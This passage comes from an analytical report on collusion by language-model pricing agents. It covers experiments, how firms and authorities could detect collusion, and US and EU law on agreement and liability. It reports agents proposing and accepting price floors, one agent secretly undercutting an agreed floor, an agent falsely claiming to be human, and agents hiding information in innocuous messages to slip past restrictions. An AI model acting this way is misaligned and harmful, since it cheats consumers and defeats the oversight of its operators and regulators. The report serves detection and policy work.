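| Qwen3-8B, with a prompt only | 1.86 | 0.09 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, with a prompt only | 1.23 | 1.01 | Unclear |

The two trained agents charged almost the same price and earned the same profit when paired with copies of themselves, but only the one trained against an undercutting rival punished price cuts. Only four of nine training runs produced this behavior. Qwen3-8B's index fell from 1.86 to 0.98 when the currency changed, so its high prices came at least partly from the numbers in the prompt. GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine pricing agents working from a prompt alone that punished price cuts, and only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel.

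A firm that deploys an agent can run this test without access to a competitor's agent. The firm puts its agent in a simulated market, forces the simulated rival to cut its price and watches how the agent responds. If the agent can message rivals, the firm could run the test once with the message channel open and once with it closed. That would show whether the agent responds to a price cut with a lower price, a threat or an offer to return to the old price.

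### What a firm can put on record

A firm can use these experiments to decide what to record about its efforts to prevent price agreements, whether or not the law treats such efforts as a defence or a reason for a smaller fine. The record can include the full prompt, with the wording of the agent's goal and any ban on price floors and market division. The effects of bans varied widely, so test runs with and without the ban, in a market like the firm's own, are stronger evidence than the ban itself.

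The firm can also keep the monitor's log of vetoes and revisions, the settings that blocked messages to rivals, and the agent's responses to forced price cuts. It needs to record the exact model version with each result. The agent's statement that it did not collude adds little evidence, given what Anto and Vazquez found about notes and justifications. Testing need not be expensive, since Garra's complete set of experiments cost roughly $100.

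## Evidence from deployed agents and the limits of simulation

A limited search of news reports, legal updates and research papers up to December 2026 found no investigation, complaint or documented case of language-model agents from competing firms agreeing on prices by message. The cases that lawyers and authorities call algorithmic collusion mostly involve rivals that use the same pricing software.

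In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) announced an investigation of the hotel chains Hilton, IHG and Marriott. It suspects them of sharing pricing data through a tool operated by another company, CoStar, according to the law firm TLT's briefing *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. In the United States, much of the litigation involves RealPage, which sells rent-pricing software to landlords. *Collusion By Code* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a November 2025 settlement that bars RealPage from using real-time, granular pricing data. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that an appeals court has revived other claims over shared pricing software. The European Commission also has several algorithmic pricing investigations under way, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and any of them could involve language models.

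The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) recounts an older British case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to keep to the deal. The software only carried out an agreement that people had made.

The absence of cases would be stronger evidence if such agreements were easy to discover. Suppose each agreement had a one-in-twenty chance of having been exposed by now by authorities, customers or journalists. If ten agreements existed, there would be a 60 percent chance that none had been exposed, and with sixty the chance would be just under 5 percent. The true rate of discovery could be much lower. The CMA offers up to £250,000 to anyone who reports a cartel, and leniency to members that confess, but both depend on somebody knowing about the agreement, and when two agents make it by themselves, it's possible that nobody knows until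 someone reads the logs.

There may also be little collusion to find yet. The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2026), consulted businesses about AI agents, and several named collusion between agents as a potential risk. The authority concluded in July that agents' scope was still too narrow for algorithmic cartels, because they could not yet negotiate or truly represent a buyer on their own. This reasoning applies better to shopping agents than to sellers' agents, which need only a price list and an e-mail account to propose a price floor to a rival.

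### Real sales in Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the closest thing to a real market in which agents exchange messages. For one week in December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price, and the answers shaped the agent's system prompt. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled on Slack, and no human approved the deals or could step in. They agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

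The experiment tested bargaining between buyers and sellers, not coordination between rivals. Anthropic writes that it did not make the market especially competitive, and its account describes no price agreements between sellers. Most sellers had little reason to seek one, since a person selling a single snowboard has few rivals and no future profit to protect once it is sold. But the agents negotiated and closed real deals in ordinary language without a set procedure, and a price agreement would require the same ability.

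Anthropic also ran three versions of the market in which nobody carried out the deals. In two of them, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5. Across all the versions, buyers with Opus agents paid about $2.45 less for the same item than buyers with Haiku agents, roughly an eighth of the average price. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. If people overlook a difference of that size, a competition authority can't count on customers to complain about a price floor.

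### How far the simulations carry over

Many of the agents in the vending-machine games knew they were in a simulation, and Opus 4.8 reasoned about what the game's rules allowed, so the games probably overstate how readily agents collude. But awareness could also make agents look less willing to collude than they are, because an agent that suspects a safety test may refuse for that reason. This could explain some of Opus 5.5's thirty refusals.

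Andon Labs replies that agents have not been proven able to tell a game from reality. Project Deal gives some reason to doubt that they can. While arranging a real outing with an employee's dog, one agent excused a late reply by writing that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human on the internet and had lost track of the fact that it was an AI agent. An agent that makes this mistake may not reliably notice that its customers are real.

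Researchers could run the same game with and without clues that it is a simulation, such as implausible suppliers and dates, and compare how often agents propose agreements. This would measure the effect of awareness. They could also test agents with real customers. One company could put several vending machines in its own building, each run by a separate agent. Because the company would own all the machines, any price agreement would not be between competing firms.

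Experimenters also give the agents a way to message each other. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three sellers of identical goods could communicate and had no instruction to collude. In one simulation, an agent would try a higher price and the others would follow. In another, the agents agreed to fix prices from the start. An agent in such a game has little to use the channel for except discussing prices, whereas a business agent has other work to do and may not have its rivals' addresses. The experiments therefore probably overstate how often business agents would contact their rivals.

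That bias may be modest. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes incidents in 2026 in which agents coordinated through channels that nobody had given them for that purpose. Developers are also standardising communication between agents, for instance with the A2A protocol that the Autorité de la concurrence discusses, so firms may open channels to each other's agents for ordinary business. A better experiment would give agents e-mail and web access, put the rivals' addresses on their public websites but not in the brief, and count how many agents look them up and propose a price.

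Rival agents in the experiments often run on copies of one model, which could make agreement look easier than it would be between real firms. Agents may also favour rivals that run on similar models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a finding by Papachristou and Yuan that language models forming networks prefer links to similar models. But when agents could not exchange messages, markets with a mix of models were not reliably less collusive, and real firms may choose from only a few developers. The Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, a summary of its opinion, puts the combined market share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84 percent. If firms bought pricing agents independently in those proportions, at least 23 percent of rival pairs would share a developer, though not necessarily a model. A useful test would compare same-model and mixed groups, each with and without messaging.

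Most briefs also set profit as the only goal. A real shop wants to keep its regular customers and its reputation, and telling its agent to gain market share gives the agent a reason to undercut rivals. Simulations with a profit-only goal therefore probably overstate collusion, though firms can also set goals that push prices up, as the chief executive's demand for margins did in the auctions. Researchers could start with the instructions that businesses use and remove one goal at a time.

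Whether an agent fixes prices depends on its training as well as its prompt. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and that the company left both out for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, so Anderson's report that the behaviour disappeared is too strong. If Anthropic's explanation is right, a simulation's results may not hold for the developer's next model, even in the same market.

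Costs and demand are much simpler in the experiments than in business. In the standard pricing game, every seller learns every price before the next round, so it notices a price cut immediately. Suppose instead that the others take m days to notice. The cheat then collects almost the whole joint profit on each of those days, and keeping to the agreement is at least as good only when

Π / (N(1 − δ)) ≥ Π(1 − δᵐ) / (1 − δ), which rearranges to δᵐ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

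With two sellers, the threshold for δ is 0.5 when the delay is one day, as before, but rises to about 0.91 when the delay is a week. Private discounts and unpredictable demand can both cause such delays, because a seller that loses customers can't tell whether a rival has cheated or business is just slow. Simple simulations therefore probably overstate how long agreements last.

Simple pricing games may also understate what messages add, because silent agents would find it harder to coordinate if they had many products and did not know each other's costs. Researchers could test this by hiding the sellers' costs, delaying the price data and making demand fluctuate, comparing talking and silent agents after each change. If the gap between the two groups widened, the small effects of messages in the simple games would be a poor guide to their effects in real markets.

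### What an investigator could find

An authority with both firms' logs could establish which agent proposed a price, when the other accepted and what each charged next. Each firm's log should contain both agents' messages, but only its own agent's private reasoning. That reasoning could reveal whether the agent understood a message as an offer, or accepted it while planning to cheat. It is weaker evidence of why a price rose, so *Who Leads and Who Collects* treats its agents' notes only as descriptions.

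A replay would give better evidence of whether a rival's message caused an agent to raise its price. An investigator could restore the agent to its state just before the message arrived, delete the message and run the agent many times to see whether it still raised its price. Fish and colleagues' experiment with planted notes worked in a similar way. The investigator would need the exact model version, prompt, memory and settings as well as the messages. If another language model chose which messages to examine, it might flag ordinary bargaining as collusion, as probably happened in the auctions.

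Agents might also write messages that investigators can't understand. The CMA cites an experiment by Motwani and colleagues (2024) in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) also warn that communication between agents could drift into forms that humans can't read.

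Investigators might still be able to prove that the systems were in contact. *Cum poate inteligența artificială să mențină prețurile ridicate*, a summary in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul of an article by Cătălin Suliman and Germin Petcu, suggests comparing the timing of messages with each system's price history and its reactions to the other's changes. Investigators could also cut the link between the systems. A subsequent fall in prices would be a relevant clue but not proof of an illegal agreement. Steady prices would not clear the firms, because the people in Fonseca and Normann's experiment kept prices high after they could no longer chat.

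Authorities can also look for suspicious prices without access to messages. This works best in public tenders, which leave a record of every bid. According to Moskva 24, in October 2026 Russia's competition authority opened its first case based on signs of collusion that its AI system had found by itself. The authority alleges that two companies only pretended to compete in tenders worth more than 675 million roubles for maintaining children's educational buildings near Moscow.

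A screen that checks only whether each firm's prices are too high can miss collusion, even when it has every bid. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) analyses sellers that each bid high as often as before but coordinate which auctions they bid high in. Suppose two sellers each bid 10 half the time and 14 the other half, and the buyer takes the lower bid. If they bid independently, the buyer pays 14 in a quarter of the auctions and 11 on average. If they always bid high together, the buyer pays 14 half the time and 12 on average, although each seller still bids 14 only half the time.

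The two sellers in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* bid high in the same auctions, although they never communicate. A test that examines each seller's bids separately, and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest sellers, would flag these two no more often. Checking how often both bid high together would expose the pattern, but a shared rise in costs could also produce it. Agents with a message channel could agree on which auctions to bid high in.

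Private bargaining between agents may leave even less for a screen to examine. An article summarised by PYMNTS, a payments news site, gives the example of agents negotiating over the last seat on a flight. The agents might reach cartel-like outcomes through private, unrecorded exchanges that people may not be able to read, and there would be no public price for an authority to audit.

An authority could collect receipts from the buyers, but individual prices vary for many reasons other than collusion. In Project Deal, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $38 in one version and $65 in another, and the difference was the model that represented the seller. To tell a cartel from ordinary haggling, the authority would need the sellers' messages to one another. Firms may not have kept these unless the law requires them to, as some proposals would.

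## When agents' messages count as an agreement in law

In both the United States and the European Union, sellers that do not dominate a market may legally charge high prices as long as each decides alone. An authority that obtained messages between two sellers' agents would therefore have to show that the messages amount to an agreement. No court appears to have ruled on messages between language-model agents, so any answer has to come from decisions about people and companies. The answer also depends on a separate legal question, whether an agent's message counts as a statement by the firm that uses the agent. The worked answers below assume that it does.

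### The American test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts read the three words as one requirement, an agreement between separate parties. The restraint must also be unreasonable, but nobody has to prove this in a price-fixing case. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co., Inc.* (1940), a case about oil companies that had propped up spot-market prices, the U.S. Supreme Court held that price-fixing agreements are unlawful per se, or in themselves. A defendant cannot argue that its prices were reasonable or that competition had become ruinous. The ruling also covers agreements to stabilise prices, so Claude Fable 5's idea of presenting an agreement as "market stabilization" would not have been a defence.

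The dispute is therefore usually about whether the parties agreed at all. The leading description of an agreement comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Tobacco Co. v. U. S.* (1946). The big cigarette makers raised their list prices together in 1931, during the Depression, and cut them together in 1933 when cheaper brands took more than a fifth of the market. They raised them again once those brands had faded. When one company announced an increase, dealers tried to buy the others' brands at the old price, but the others refused to fill the orders until they had raised their own prices, although a company acting alone would normally have welcomed the extra sales.

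The appeal concerned monopolisation, which falls under a different section of the Act, but courts also use the decision's account of conspiracy in Section 1 cases. A jury may find a conspiracy where the parties shared a "unity of purpose", a "common design and understanding" or a "meeting of minds". No formal agreement is necessary, and either a course of dealing or an exchange of words may prove the conspiracy.

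*Monsanto Co. v. Spray-Rite Service Corp.* (1984) made the standard of proof more exact. Monsanto had stopped supplying a discount distributor of its herbicides after other distributors complained about the discounts. The U.S. Supreme Court held that complaints followed by a termination were not enough to prove an agreement. The evidence must tend to exclude the possibility that the parties acted independently, and must show "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". The distributor still won, partly because of evidence about how Monsanto treated other price cutters. Monsanto had warned them that they would not get enough of a new herbicide unless they charged its suggested prices. One refused until its parent company intervened, then told Monsanto that it would charge the suggested price.

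Under a footnote in the judgment, quoted in *Proof of a Vertical Conspiracy under Monsanto*, the manufacturer must have sought the distributor's agreement and the distributor must have communicated it; merely charging the suggested price is not enough. If agents can message each other, their logs would contain both the request and the answering "yes".

Most plaintiffs have no such logs. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers complained that regional companies had all stayed out of one another's territories. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a complaint about parallel conduct must describe a context that suggests a preceding agreement. Otherwise the case ends before the plaintiffs can demand the defendants' documents.

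*Twombly* repeats an older formula in which an agreement may be "tacit or express", but a tacit agreement is different from what economists call tacit collusion. A tacit agreement is a real understanding that the parties never put into words, and Section 1 covers it. Tacit collusion is what the Court calls conscious parallelism, which is lawful.

### The European test

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between undertakings that restrict competition. It also prohibits concerted practices, a looser kind of coordination for which Section 1 of the US Sherman Act has no separate term.

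The EU courts require a concurrence of wills for an agreement, but the parties can express it in any form. The courts applied this test in *Bayer*, decided in 2000 and upheld in 2004. Bayer had cut deliveries of a heart drug to French and Spanish wholesalers that were reselling it in Britain, where it cost more. The European Commission argued that the wholesalers had accepted an export ban by continuing to order. The courts disagreed, because the wholesalers had tried to get round the policy and Bayer had not sought their consent to it. As in *Monsanto*, one side's policy and the other side's reaction were not enough to make an agreement.

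A concerted practice requires less than an agreement. In *Anic* (1999), a polypropylene cartel case, the Court of Justice described it as coordination, short of an agreement, in which firms knowingly substitute cooperation for the risks of competition. It requires contact between the firms, later conduct on the market, and a causal link between the two. The authority does not have to prove the link, because the Court presumes that a firm that stays in the market takes account of what its rivals have told it, unless the firm proves otherwise. Andres and Bruttel note that the Commission used the same presumption in its 2010 decision on air freight.

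In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), five Dutch mobile operators met once and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers. The Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough for a concerted practice, and that the presumption applies to it. It also held that the firms need not have discussed consumer prices. By this reasoning, a single exchange of e-mails about a wholesale discount could be enough.

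A firm can escape the presumption by reporting the plan to the authorities or by publicly distancing itself, which means making clear to the others that it rejects the plan. In *Eturas* (2016), the Court of Justice accepted that travel agencies could be taken to have agreed to a message from their shared booking system if they knew of it and did not object. Andres and Bruttel found that openly unwanted chats did not raise prices, which gives some support for treating a refusal differently.

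### Four exchanges

The table applies both systems to exchanges like those in the experiments.

| Exchange | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A seller proposes a floor, and its rival accepts and follows it | Agreement | Agreement |
| The rival accepts the floor but secretly undercuts it | Agreement | Agreement |
| The rival does not reply | No agreement, unless its prices then move as proposed | Probably a concerted practice, if the rival knew of the proposal and kept selling |
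| The rival refuses, and prices then rise together | No agreement without further evidence | Probably no infringement |

In one of its vending-machine games, Claude Opus 4.8 sent a rival a written acceptance before raising its prices, which is a clear case of agreement. The rival had sought its assent and received it, which satisfies *Monsanto*, and the two messages express a concurrence of wills. Nobody would need to infer an agreement from the prices. The agent's private remark that "the collusion held perfectly" would only confirm that it had understood the deal.

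Vaguer terms would probably still count as an agreement. The two Gemini agents named no target price, but they agreed on an increase. Their statements that they did not intend explicit collusion do not amount to a refusal, because they accepted the increase. An agreement would be harder to prove between the sellers who answered one another with a tilde or an arrow. Under American law, an agreement does not have to be in words, but an authority would have to show that the recipients understood the symbol as assent, perhaps by using their private notes.

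Agents that agree on a price floor have still made an agreement if one of them then undercuts it, because Section 1 does not require any act to carry the agreement out. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a $2.15 floor and its rivals accepted, so the agreement was already in place when Sol immediately charged $2.14. Asil and Wollmann's *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?* quotes a leading American treatise by Areeda and Hovenkamp, which treats outward signs of assent as an agreement even if a party privately intends to perform badly "or not at all". So Sol's firm could not defend itself with notes showing that the agent had meant to cheat from the start.

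The result is the same under European law, where Article 101 applies to an agreement whose object is to fix prices, even if prices do not change. Andres and Bruttel cite the *Lombard Club* case about Austrian banks for this point. The EU courts have also observed that a cartel member that departs from the agreed price may simply be exploiting the cartel for its own benefit. The one cent that Sol's customers saved could affect a claim for damages, but the agreement would still exist.

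The two systems treat silence differently. Many of the proposals in Lech Mazur's auctions end in "Agree?", with no answer on record. If the rival neither replies nor changes its prices, an American court would have nothing to treat as communicated assent. If the rival had been asking 60 and moves to the proposed 70 in the next round, its silence is a much weaker defence. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter that demanded minimum ticket prices and named all eight as recipients. The distributors went along with its main demands, and the Supreme Court allowed the inference that they had agreed with one another. Andres and Bruttel read the case to mean that even knowing of a plan without objecting to it is enough. But the distributors had also acted on the plan, unlike an agent that ignores a proposal and keeps its old prices.

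In the EU, the authority would first have to prove that the rival knew of the proposal it did not answer. The log would at least show whether the firm's agent had received it. The firm would then have to rebut the presumption that it used what it had learned, which it might do by showing that its price stayed steady. A firm that blocks rivals' messages before they reach its agent is in a better position than one whose agent reads them and does not reply. If messages do get through, the safest instruction to the agent is to refuse any proposal in writing and alert a person.

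Elsewhere in the July games, Sol refused Opus 5's offer of wholesale discounts tied to certain retail prices. Suppose both agents had then raised their retail prices by the same amount. The refusal would suggest that Sol acted alone, and the matching increases could have an innocent cause, such as higher supplier prices or one agent copying the other's public price. Under *Twombly*, such parallel conduct is neutral. A judge might still let the case go forward because of the recorded proposal, but to win, the plaintiff would need evidence that the refusal was a pretence. That evidence could come from Sol's private reasoning or a later message.

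In *Twombly*, the Court noted that both sides accepted it as suspicious when several competitors make complex and unprecedented pricing changes at the very same time, for no other discernible reason. If people at two firms introduced identical new price schedules on the same night, that would be hard to explain without an agreement. The inference of an agreement is weaker when both firms use copies of the same model, because the copies may make the same choice independently, as many of Anthropic's agents did in the shared computer-game task. A court would need to know how often two copies produce the same schedule from the same market data, which the parties could test.

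Under European law, Sol's refusal would count as distancing as long as everyone involved in the plan learned of it. If a third seller had joined the discussion, a private "no" to Opus 5 might not be enough. If the refusal did count, the presumption would no longer apply, and the authority would have only the prices as evidence. The Court of Justice held in *Wood Pulp* (1993) that parallel prices prove concertation only if there is no other plausible explanation. An agent can also undermine its refusal by revealing its next price. The reply "No, but we are going to $2.30 on Monday anyway" rejects the deal but gives the rival the information it needed to follow.

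### Invitations to collude

Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not cover attempts, so a seller whose proposal fails has not broken it. In the best-known example, Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, allegedly telephoned Howard Putnam, the chairman of Braniff Airways, and proposed that both airlines raise fares by 20 percent. Putnam did not accept, as Asil and Wollmann recount. The Department of Justice had to sue for attempted monopolisation under Section 2 instead, and in 1984 an appeals court let the case proceed. The Department could use Section 2 because the two airlines together carried most of the passengers at their shared hub in Dallas. Section 2 would not help against two small sellers in a crowded market.

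Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act covers much of the conduct that falls short of an agreement. It prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not mention an agreement. Since the early 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it against firms that invited a rival to collude, whether or not the rival accepted. In 2010, for example, it accused the truck-rental company U-Haul of inviting its competitor Budget to raise prices, and U-Haul settled. An agent's e-mail that proposes a price floor looks much like these invitations, and the FTC would not have to show that anyone answered it.

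Customers cannot sue for damages under the provision, and the usual result is an order not to repeat the conduct. Because firms have settled these cases, courts have had little chance to decide how far the FTC's theory extends. The cases also concerned executives who chose to approach a rival, whereas a firm could say that its agent wrote the e-mail unprompted. The economist Joseph Harrington has argued that Section 5 could apply even to pricing programs that learn to collude without exchanging messages. Asil and Wollmann extend his argument to programs that do send messages, which is an easier case because the invitation is in writing.

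EU law has no direct equivalent to an offence of inviting a rival to collude. If the rival clearly refuses, the firm that made the proposal will probably escape Article 101, since no one agreed to it. If the rival stays silent, both firms are at risk. In the United States, an unanswered proposal mainly puts the firm that sent it at risk.

### Whether a program can agree

All these answers treat an agent's "yes" as assent. Asil and Wollmann defend that view by arguing that agreement depends on outward words and conduct, whoever or whatever produces them. They rely on the statement in *American Tobacco* that the law condemns the result of a combination and not its form. They also warn that a firm could otherwise collude with impunity by having software do it.

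On the opposing side, Ghaemi writes in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, a survey for a 2026 workshop, that collusion has traditionally required human conspirators with intent and an explicit agreement, so autonomous agents fall outside the usual model. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, co-author of the treatise mentioned above, takes a more careful version of this view in a 2026 essay. He notes that the Sherman Act "does not specify who must do the agreeing", but concludes that algorithmic collusion needs human participation and that liability depends on what the humans agreed to do.

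Ghaemi's version is stricter than the law. The Supreme Court requires proof of criminal intent only for criminal charges, and knowledge of the probable consequences is enough to establish it. An authority or a customer bringing a civil case must prove an agreement but not criminal intent. The agreement doesn't have to be explicit, as *American Tobacco* and *Twombly* both show. The survey's point is stronger for agents that settle on high prices without communicating, because courts often find no agreement when people do the same.

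Hovenkamp's conclusion draws on cases about a different kind of software. In the litigation over RealPage's rent-pricing tool, a court described landlords who agreed to set prices using their competitors' pooled data. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), an appeals court found no unlawful agreement among hotels that bought similar software, although they followed its recommendations most of the time and could let it set prices automatically. Hovenkamp thinks *Gibson* was wrong. In both cases, the judges had to look for a commitment by the businesses because the software had made no promises to rivals. Agents that e-mail each other about a price floor make such promises, and neither court addressed how to treat those.

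The phrase "meeting of minds" is less of an obstacle to finding an agreement between agents than it sounds. *American Tobacco* lists it as one of three alternatives, though the other two, "unity of purpose" and "common design and understanding", also suggest a mind. More importantly, courts can't observe minds, so they infer a meeting of minds from letters, phone calls and prices. They do this even for companies, which have no minds of their own.

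However, in every one of those cases a person made the decision behind the letter. Someone at Monsanto's reluctant distributor, for example, decided to give in. Courts have never had to say whether the outward signs are themselves the agreement or only evidence of something a person decided. If they are only evidence, a firm could rebut them by showing that nobody there knew of its agents' messages, but this would be no defence if the signs are the agreement. The rule that private reservations don't count suggests that the signs are the agreement, but it was made with people in mind who choose what to say. Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar whom Andres and Bruttel quote, complains that the seemingly clear rules on agreement "are entirely unclear upon examination".

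Asil and Wollmann also borrow an argument from Alan Turing, who pointed out that we credit other people with thought based on what they say and do, and argued that we should do the same for a machine whose answers are as good. A judge is unlikely to want to decide a cartel case on that basis. In one session of Asil and Wollmann's own trials, ChatGPT accepted a joint 20 percent price increase, but in another it replied that it had no authority to accept offers. A firm could use this to argue that such inconsistent answers do not show a "conscious commitment" to anything.

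That argument works better against a chatbot answering a single question than against a pricing agent with notes and a history. An agent that accepts a price floor, writes it into its plans and charges it for weeks is committed in the sense that matters to customers. Neither an economist nor a court could tell from a pricing log whether the commitment was conscious.

### What contract law adds

A similar problem arose in contract law when websites began to sell goods without a person approving each order. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that 49 American states have adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to one without a person reviewing it. Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also accepts contracts made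 by electronic agents.

This defeats the broad claim that no deal can exist unless a person assents to it at the time. It also supports a literal argument under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, whose list of forbidden arrangements begins with the word "contract". If two programs can form a contract to sell a thousand bottles at $2.15, they can arguably also form one not to sell any bottle for less. No court would enforce that price floor, but Section 1 has always covered agreements that courts refuse to enforce.

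According to the drafters' comments, the electronic agent is a tool, and the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". The assent therefore belongs to the business that runs the program, and the comparison does not prove that programs themselves can have a meeting of minds. If cartel law took the same approach, the dispute about minds would be unnecessary, and the only question would be whether to attribute the agent's messages to the business.

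A court could decline to apply the rule in these electronic-sales statutes to the Sherman Act. Legislatures passed the statutes to remove doubts about electronic sales, and none has told courts to read the Sherman Act the same way. The model statute also applies only between parties that have agreed to deal electronically, although a court may infer this from their conduct. A shop that opens an online checkout has clearly agreed to do so, but if a shop gives its agent an e-mail account for ordering stock, it is less clear that the shop has agreed to negotiate with a rival by e-mail. Enforcing an online order also protects a buyer who relied on it, whereas a prison sentence under the Sherman Act needs a stronger justification than convenience.

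The outward view therefore seems likely to prevail in civil cases, where courts already infer agreement from conduct and where the alternative would reward firms for not reading their agents' messages. The outcome in criminal cases is much less certain. In the EU, the word "knowingly" in the definition of a concerted practice gives a firm some grounds for a defence. But if an authority there could show that the firm knew of the contact, it could rely on the presumption instead of arguing that a machine can agree.

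### Two firms and one model

Rival firms often buy their agents from the same developer. The parties to an agreement are the firms, not the model, so they can conspire even if one model cannot conspire with itself. In *Copperweld* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire under Section 1, because they do not pursue separate interests. The Court limited its decision to that relationship, in a passage that Collins reproduces in *Antitrust Law*, a New York University course text. A company and its own employee also count as one party. Two shops that license the same model, however, have different owners and separate profits, and before the agreement each had its own reason to undercut the other.

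A shared supplier doesn't change that, just as a shared telephone company wouldn't. Even a much closer connection may not. In *American Needle* (2010), the teams of the National Football League had pooled the licensing of their logos in a jointly owned company. The Supreme Court held that Section 1 still applied to them because each team remained a separate business with its own interests. EU law reaches a similar result through the concept of an undertaking, which can include a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls but not two independent firms that use the same software.

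Agents that all work for one company could e-mail each other about a price floor without breaking Section 1, because the company would only be setting its own prices.

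## When a firm is liable for what its agent agreed

Once an authority has shown that rival companies' agents made an agreement, it must still show that the agreement counts as the companies' own, a step lawyers call attribution. Companies act only through people and machines, so courts have often had to decide whose acts count as a company's own. They hold a company strictly responsible for what its employees do and less strictly for what an independent contractor does. If the company used a tool, the act is already the company's own and needs no attribution.

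Courts have hardly begun to decide which of these a language-model agent resembles. Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, reports "next to no precedent" in Europe on AI pricing tools. For most firms, the classification makes little difference to whether they have broken the law, but it can determine whether anyone may punish them.

The analogies lead to different results in the following invented case. A retailer buys kettles for $15 and sells them for $20. It has an agent that sets its prices and can e-mail wholesalers. In the system prompt, the retailer tells the agent to maximise profit and never to collude with competitors. Two rivals' agents then e-mail the retailer's agent to propose that nobody sell the kettle for less than $22, and it accepts. All three shops charge $22 for three months, and nobody at the retailer reads the e-mails until a competition authority asks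 for them.

### If the agent is like an employee

The American rule on a company's liability for its employees' acts comes from outside cartel law. In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad* (1909), a railroad had paid illegal rebates on sugar shipments. The US Supreme Court held that Congress could make the company itself criminally liable for what its staff did within the scope of their jobs. The Sherman Act does not expressly impose this liability, but courts have read it as doing so. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explained this reading in detail in *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972).

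Hotels and other businesses in Portland, Oregon, formed an association to attract conventions. They asked suppliers to contribute 1 percent of their sales to member hotels, and the hotels agreed to buy less from any supplier that refused. At one hotel, the manager and his assistant testified that they had twice told the hotel's buyer to stay out of the boycott. The buyer admitted that he had threatened a supplier anyway, because he was angry with its representative.

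The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of the company that ran the hotel. It held that a company is liable for what its legal agents, the people who act on its behalf, do within the scope of their work, even if they violate company policy and express instructions. The buyer had complete authority to choose suppliers, so the threat fell within his job. The company was liable even though he had acted out of anger and the hotel's manager had been acquitted.

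The kettle agent's job is to set prices, and it accepted the price floor while pursuing the goal the retailer set. If a court treats the agent as an employee, the agreement counts as the retailer's, and the ban in the prompt is no defence.

The Ninth Circuit's reasons apply surprisingly well to software. The court observed that owners press their staff for profit, and that staff under this pressure are least likely to take seriously a general instruction to obey the Sherman Act. A prompt that sets profit as the goal and adds a line against collusion creates much the same conflict, and in one experiment a much longer ban barely changed how often agents divided a market. The court also thought that punishing individual employees deters little, because it is hard to find out who was responsible and the company keeps the profit. When an agent made the deal, there may be no individual to punish.

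The court wrote that the company could not escape liability by issuing general instructions without enforcing them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks". If the retailer did enforce its instructions, it could argue that it should not be liable. But the rule the court announced just before that sentence has no such exception, so the retailer could not safely rely on this argument.

Customers who sue for damages can also cite the US Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes boiler safety codes that most American states have adopted. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market for a device that shuts off a boiler before it runs dry, was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the code. When a small competitor, Hydrolevel, won one of McDonnell & Miller's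 important customers, the vice-president and the subcommittee's chairman drafted an inquiry to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's. The chairman then wrote the society's reply. The reply, sent on the society's letterhead, in effect declared Hydrolevel's device unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen passed the message on to customers. Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except its lawsuit, for salvage value.

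The Court held the society liable because the two men had acted with apparent authority, meaning that outsiders had reason to think they spoke for it. The society was liable whether or not the men had meant to benefit it, and whether or not it had approved what they did. The Court reasoned that requiring approval would encourage the society to supervise its legal agents as little as possible, since it could avoid liability by staying ignorant. The retailer's best excuse, that nobody had read the e-mails, therefore fails.

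Apparent authority applies less clearly to a secret price floor than to the letter about boilers. The doctrine protects outsiders who trust what a legal agent tells them. Boiler customers had trusted the letter, whereas kettle buyers never saw the e-mails. The rival shops did see them, but a rival that joins a cartel has no claim to protection. However, the Court also relied on the society being best placed to prevent the abuse, and the retailer is in the same position.

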